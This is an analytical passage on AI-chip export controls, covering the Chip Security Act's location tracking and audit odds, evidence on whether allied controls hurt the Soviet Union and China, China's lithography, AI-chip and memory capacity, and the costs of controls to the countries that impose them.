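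The department would have a year to issue a final rule. It could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. The requirement would apply to chips exported or transferred after the rule takes effect, so chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner would apparently escape it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need only ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That is enough staff to write rules and process reports, but not to inspect many data centres.

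Chip companies first objected that tracking chips might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, though its new tracking software suggests that Foster is right.

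Other critics doubt that knowing a chip's location is useful. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location check can't show who is using a chip remotely, but it could still reveal that the chip had left Singapore for China.

Foreign buyers worry more about privacy and security. They may not want the US government to know how many chips they own or where the chips are, and a hacker might exploit any feature that transmits information about a chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only about credible signs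 of diversion or tampering. That is less reassuring because the Commerce Department could keep its own record. But the June text states that the bill does not direct the department to require remote off switches or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

Allied governments also object that the checks would take place on their territory under American law, while chips inside the United States would be exempt. American officials need Malaysia's consent to inspect a building in Kuala Lumpur, but they could check the location of the chips inside remotely without that consent. This makes remote checks attractive to Washington and may make them unwelcome in Malaysia. Sharing the results with Malaysia could help, since it has asked for much the same information.

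### How much a random inspection can find

Suppose 5% of the sites with AI chips have diverted some of them, and inspectors visit 45 sites at random. Each visit has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that all 45 visits find nothing is 0.95^45, or about 10%, so the inspectors have about a 90% chance of catching at least one offender.

That result assumes that inspectors notice every diversion and that offenders cannot prepare for them. It gets much worse if either assumption fails.

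| What happens | Chance that one visit finds a diversion | Chance that 45 visits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of sites have diverted chips, and inspectors always notice | 5% | 90% |
| Inspectors notice only half of the diversions | 2.5% | 68% |
| Only 1% of sites have diverted chips | 1% | 36% |
| 5% have diverted chips, but nine in ten hide it after advance warning | 0.5% | 20% |

The Chip Security Act leaves room for audits to be announced in advance, which is a weakness. Rehman (2026) observes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill asks for "periodic" audits but does not say that they must be random or come at short notice. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations.

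Inspectors also need a complete list of sites to choose from at random, and Malaysia does not have one. The companies most likely to divert chips are the least likely to appear on a list. Where officials have a good list, a small country needs fewer visits than the basic calculation suggests. If all of Malaysia's 117 approved projects were operating and six had diverted chips, 45 random visits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, because they would cover more than a third of the sites.

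Catching one offender may not deter the rest. If 50 of 1,000 sites had diverted chips, 45 visits would catch two or three of the 50 on average. Each offender would have a 4.5% chance of a visit, so the penalty would have to be more than 22 times the profit to make diversion unprofitable on average. If the profit was a fifth of the chips' value, the maximum American fine of twice their value would be only ten times the profit. Prison and the loss of future supplies add to the punishment, but raising offenders' chance of a visit is a better deterrent. CSET's proposal would do that by using location checks to decide which sites to inspect.

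## Judging whether the pressure worked

An analyst judging the pressure has to find out whether the ally adopted the control, whether its companies obeyed it, and whether the target ended up with less or worse technology. The third has to be checked separately because a control may hardly affect the target even if the ally catches every smuggler.

### Where the evidence comes from

An analyst can compare the rule in an ally's official gazette with the sender's request line by line, checking the products, technical limits, destinations, exemptions and starting date. But officials may approve almost every application under a rule that looks strict, so the analyst also needs the number of licences granted and refused, which governments often keep secret. The ally's adoption of a rule also doesn't show that pressure was the cause, unless the ally reversed an earlier decision, as the Dutch did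 with the EUV machine.

Trade statistics help to show whether companies obeyed the controls. Every shipment should appear in both the ally's export figures and the target's import figures. A large difference between the two may mean that goods travelled through a third country, but it can also come from shipping costs or different ways of classifying goods. Broad categories can also mislead. According to China Economic Review's *Japan’s chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics* (2026), Japan sold China nearly 48% more integrated circuits in 2025 but less chipmaking equipment. A combined figure could make Japan's equipment controls appear to have failed.

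Company accounts are more detailed, but China's share of a company's sales can fall simply because sales elsewhere grow, as ASML expects in 2026. The value of sales to China is a better guide. 华侨网's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (2026), which repeats a Nikkei Asia report, says five large Japanese toolmakers sold China ¥1.47 trillion of equipment in the year to March 2026, 12% less than the year before, although the headline gives 10%. Even a fall in value doesn't prove compliance, because customers who stockpiled earlier need fewer machines now and some have switched to Chinese ones.

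The effect on the target is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe what the target would have had without the control.

### An example with 100 tools

Suppose a target buys 100 chipmaking tools a year, 40 from the sender and 60 from the sender's allies. The sender bans its own sales, and the allies' companies replace 30 of the 40 missing tools. Later the allies join the ban, but a tenth of their original sales still reach the target, and the target's own toolmakers supply 20.

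| | From the sender | From allies | Domestic | Total | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 | – |
| The sender acts alone | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 10% |
| The allies join | 0 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 74% |

The sender's own ban costs the target 10 tools a year, and the allies' decision to join costs it another 64.

The 74% figure still needs some corrections. If each domestic tool processes half as many wafers as a foreign one, the 20 domestic tools are equivalent to 10 foreign ones, and the real fall is 84%. If the target's industry was growing and would have bought 130 tools without the controls, 26 tools is 80% below that level.

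Chipmaking tools last for decades, so a drop in purchases takes time to matter. Suppose a target that already has 500 tools buys 26 a year instead of 100. After one year it has 526 tools instead of 600, or 12% fewer. After five years it has 630 instead of 1,000, or 37% fewer. An analyst who checked the target's chip output after one year would probably conclude too early that the controls had failed.

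Domestic toolmakers' share of the market rises from nothing to 77%, but the country is buying far fewer tools than before.

### How far CoCom held back Soviet computing

The Soviet Union fell behind in computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when the United States and the Soviet Union first delivered civilian products that did the same job. It put the Soviet lag at three to five years in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. An American company had delivered a commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985.

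Measuring a country's lag by first deliveries understates it if the country can build a few good machines but struggles to make more. The CIA thought the Soviet lag would be at least several years longer if volume and quality were taken into account. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that.

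The gap did not close later in the decade. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of the 1987 report, put the Soviet Union about five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology. Their *Finding Common Ground* (1991) estimated a lag of at least five to ten years, and cited US government estimates that the United States led in 15 of 20 military-related fields in 1990, up from 13 in 1986.

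None of this shows that CoCom caused the lag. The CIA blamed central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and managers who had no reason to take risks. Its report also describes a case that export controls did not block. A Japanese company built the Soviet Union a complete factory in Yerevan for a type of computer memory and handed it over in December 1976. The company stopped making that kind of memory the same year. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The Japanese equipment was apparently fine, but the Soviet metals used in it were poor.

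Soviet organisations also wasted much of what they obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee pursuing the same IBM computer. The National Academies panel thought that copying Western equipment might have prolonged the Soviet lag, since the originals were out of date by the time the copies worked.

There is also evidence that the controls hurt the Soviet Union. Papers that a KGB officer gave to French intelligence in 1981 show that it filled more than 3,500 internal requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. About 70% of the items it acquired were under export control. The controls failed to stop many acquisitions, but the Soviet Union would hardly have run such a large operation to get things it could easily buy or make.

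The best measurement comes from East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial espionage and productivity*, used the complete record of industrial information that informants in West Germany supplied between 1970 and 1989 to estimate how much the espionage raised East German productivity. According to a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF (2020), they found that East German productivity would have been 10.3% lower in 1989 without it. In electronics, espionage had raised productivity by 41%. If stolen documents helped that much, legal access to Western machines and engineers would probably have helped too. But West Germany was still 3.6 times as productive, so even successful spying closed only a small part of the gap.

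*Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023) argues that export controls played a critical role in the West's Cold War victory, but that the communist countries made the job easier by isolating themselves. Cappiello's University of Maryland thesis argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the technology gap. In 1985 the Pentagon tried to estimate what Western technology was worth to the Soviet military, but the National Academies panel found both its method and its conclusions unconvincing.

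CoCom probably added to a lag that the Soviet system would have produced anyway, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many years it added. The CIA expected that complete factories or detailed know-how from the West would let the Soviet Union narrow a particular gap, at least for a time. This suggests that controls on manufacturing equipment mattered more than controls on finished computers.

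### China's supply of chipmaking tools

China is in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was, because its companies sell to the world and can hire engineers from ASML and TSMC. China's market for chipmaking equipment stayed level in 2025, at $49.3 billion, but Chinese toolmakers gained market share from foreign ones. ASML's sales to China fell by about 7% that year. Three of the five Japanese toolmakers, those that make equipment for building circuits on wafers, lost nearly 20% of their Chinese sales in the year to March 2026.

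How much equipment Chinese companies supply depends on the measure. The Japanese research firm MIR puts their share of this wafer-processing equipment at 21% by value in 2025, up from 10% in 2021. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites a Chinese firm that puts their share at 23% of spending on new equipment but 35% of the machines installed. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that the installed share was about 25% a year earlier. If the 23% and the 35% describe the same machines, the average foreign machine cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one. Chinese companies are evidently doing best in cheaper equipment.

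Chinese toolmakers are doing worst in lithography. In July 2026 Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five DUV immersion machines, which are now in factory tests for 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Chinese factories already run hundreds of foreign DUV machines. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date by which China should have a viable machine for 7-nanometre chips.

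The Chinese lithography company SMEE claims that Chinese suppliers now provide more than 90% of the key components in its machines for wafer factories (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). Such percentages are hard to interpret because a machine with 90% Chinese components may be useless without the other 10%.

China's EUV technology is further behind. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a prototype 15-watt light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, describes it as three to five years from mass production. ASML's first machines for high-volume production had sources of about 250 watts. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's progress with ASML's in 2004, 14 years before ASML shipped such a machine. China may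 well need less than 14 years. Epoch AI expects no advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030.

### China's AI chips and memory

The shortage of lithography machines limits how much computing power Chinese AI chips provide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but that together they will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's range puts the share at 6% at most.

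| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Speed of the Ascend 950 and the B300, in trillions of 4-bit operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Approximate price of those chips | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, in the processes used for the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's newer Rubin chip | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC) |

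The bottom row shows the clearest effect of pressure on an ally. SMIC can fit only half as many transistors into the same area because it has no EUV machines, which the Dutch government stopped it from buying in 2019.

Memory is an even tighter limit for now. About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and Chinese HBM is enough for only about 240,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied on Chinese HBM alone, the computing power it produces could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise the 2028 figure only to about 11%.

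These are model-based estimates of secret production, and they cover only one Chinese company, though the largest. They also use the chips' rated speed. Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because their software is less mature. But some work depends more on how fast a chip can move data, and for that work Huawei may offer as much for the money as Nvidia does.

Forecasts are even less certain. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI gives a similar figure for 2027. But Huawei announced a faster schedule in September 2026, so the gap may grow less. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that even with the new schedule, Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030.

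### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than four years. In a comparison of test scores from early 2026, the gap since 2023 averaged about seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was still a matter of months in late 2026.

One reason is that Chinese developers don't depend on Chinese chips alone. They also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, rented abroad or got through smugglers. They can publish and copy methods that make training cheaper, and they can train their models on the outputs of American models.

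*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that hardware controls are futile. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model that China's Tencent released in November 2024 and that matched or beat the best open models on several tests. Tencent trained it on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that American rules then allowed. Its engineers saved computing power by activating only part of the model at a time and using less precise numbers.

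The example shows that good engineering can make up for some missing hardware. It is weaker evidence against controls in general, because an American company designed the chips and TSMC made them. China could not have made nearly as many equivalent chips itself. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that the controls on chipmaking tools make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale leading models need, and that Chinese developers will continue to prefer Western chips when they can get them.

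Test scores may also fail to reveal a chip shortage. A developer with few chips can concentrate them on training one excellent model, but may then struggle to serve its customers or run fewer experiments for the next model. To detect the shortage, an analyst would need data on prices, waiting times and usage limits as well as test scores.

### Whether controls speed up the target's own industry

The most common objection to the controls is that they force China to build what it used to buy, because a ban gives local toolmakers the customers they need to improve. Chinese companies' share of wafer-processing equipment doubled between 2021 and 2025, which is consistent with this objection.

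Supporters reply that China would have done this anyway. Its plan to lead the world in chipmaking dates from 2014, and its government still favours local suppliers even when foreign ones are available. In the summer of 2025, for example, the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

One way to test the two explanations is to compare wafer-processing equipment, on which the American, Dutch and Japanese controls concentrate, with packaging and testing equipment, which they have affected much less. If the controls were the main cause, Chinese toolmakers should have gained more in wafer processing. MIR's figures do not show that, because the toolmakers' share of packaging and testing equipment also almost doubled over the same four years, from 19% to 36%.

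This comparison favours the view that China would have built its own industry anyway, but it has two weaknesses. A factory that has lost one foreign supplier may start replacing the others before Washington restricts them, in which case the controls would have raised the Chinese share of uncontrolled equipment too. Packaging machines are also easier to make.

The evidence from photoresist points the other way. Japan's 2023 list covers tools but not the photoresist for immersion lithography, and James reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of that market. They may have made so little progress because their customers can still buy the Japanese product, or because the chemistry is difficult.

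Better evidence would come from inside the factories. Purchase records could show whether a factory first ordered a Chinese machine before or after it lost access to the foreign one, and whether factories outside the controls made the same choice. Yearly figures for Chinese toolmakers' share of the market for each kind of tool, going back well before 2022, would show whether that share grew faster once the controls arrived. Factories' choices after a control ends would also help. If Chinese factories went back to foreign machines, the ban had been driving their choice. If they stayed with local machines, they had come to prefer them, no longer trusted foreign suppliers or were following government orders.

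Even if the controls speed up China's industry, they may be worth having. Suppose China would replace foreign lithography machines in 20 years without controls and in 12 with them. The United States and its allies would lose their leverage eight years sooner, but China would be short of machines for the 12 years before that. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive would accept that trade-off, while someone who expects a long rivalry might prefer to keep China dependent on ASML.

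### What the controls cost the countries that impose them

Lost sales are the easiest cost to count. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take nearly all of China's AI accelerator market, which Nvidia once led. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance, so American rules don't explain all of the loss.

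*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, tried to isolate the effect of the rules. It compared the share prices of American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with those of other companies around the announcements. The suppliers' shares lost about 2.5%, or $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in total. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing fell afterwards. They also dropped some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

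The controls' effect on the Chinese companies is harder to measure. The United States tends to restrict the most successful ones, so a restricted company may grow faster than an unrestricted one and still be worse off than it would have been without the controls. A fair study would compare each restricted company with a similar unrestricted one, but Huawei, for one, has no close match.

The costs were large in the Cold War too. The 1987 National Academies panel estimated that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The largest part of the loss was in sales to other Western countries, where delays and paperwork had driven customers away. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique from the same era, objected that the system required licences for about 40% of American industrial exports.

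Allied resentment can't be measured in money, but it can make the next agreement harder to reach. In the 1980s many foreign officials suspected the United States of using CoCom's exceptions to get into communist markets first, because it requested more exceptions than all the other members combined. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of this in Europe and Asia and found none. The suspicion still did harm, and Dutch and Japanese complaints about American toolmakers closely resemble it.

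Some foreign companies respond by removing American parts from their products. After the United States tightened its controls on satellites in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space designed a satellite to avoid parts covered by American arms-export rules, and a Chinese rocket launched it in 2007. American suppliers lost that business, and the US government no longer had control over the launch. But the company later learned that the rules did cover some of the parts, which an American supplier had described wrongly. ASML would find it even harder to do without American parts, since it has no other source of EUV light.
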